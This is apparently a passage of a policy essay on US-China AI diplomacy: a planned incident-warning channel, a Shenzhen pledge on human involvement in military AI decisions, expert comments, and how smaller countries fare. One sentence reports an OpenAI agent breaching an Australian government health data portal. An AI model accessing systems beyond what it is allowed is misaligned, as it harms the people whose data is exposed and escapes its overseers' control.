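The September announcement of a US-China channel for AI incidents gave no starting date and didn't settle which incidents would justify a warning or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two governments were setting up the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi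 Jinping aos EUA* described the details as still unsettled on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The Shenzhen meeting produced one new commitment, at least by the American account. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A rule for "any" decision is much broader than one for "major" actions, and he gave no way to check compliance with either. Xi's published remarks called more generally for AI to remain under human control. The promise also seems to conflict with the Pentagon's refusal to accept Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons as a condition of sale, though a human could order an operation that such weapons then carried out.

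Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for a channel to work, each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. The United States has no general federal requirement of this kind, so a federal law such as the FRONTIER Act could help diplomacy as well as domestic safety. Triolo also thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Military incidents are the most sensitive, so governments would probably be slowest to report them.

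Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks relations between the two countries may not allow much more than such limited results. A modest start still has some value. *Artificial General Intelligence: Coordination & Great Powers*, by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, came out of a 2018 workshop that Baum attended. It recommended early cooperation on concrete, low-stakes problems to build habits and institutions for harder ones. Warning a rival about a runaway program fits that advice well and doesn't require either side to reveal how capable its best models are. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

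### Countries without a large developer

Fitzgerald and colleagues saw two possible responses to the concentration of AGI research in a few countries. Policymakers could focus on the countries that have projects, or they could give the others a larger say in governance to make up for having none. The first is quicker. The argument for the second is that the risks also reach countries without developers. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, and Australian law did not govern how OpenAI trained or tested that agent.

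The rivalry also burdens other countries. The American chip rule of November requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a repost of a news report. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the chips abroad, but it also affects which local companies can build data centres.

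Some of these countries have bargaining power. The EU can set conditions for access to its market. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best chips. Countries with cheap energy can decide which data centres to allow. Most of the others have little to bargain with on their own, so a forum like the United Nations would suit them. China says it wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*), but it gives up little by saying so while the United States is opposed.
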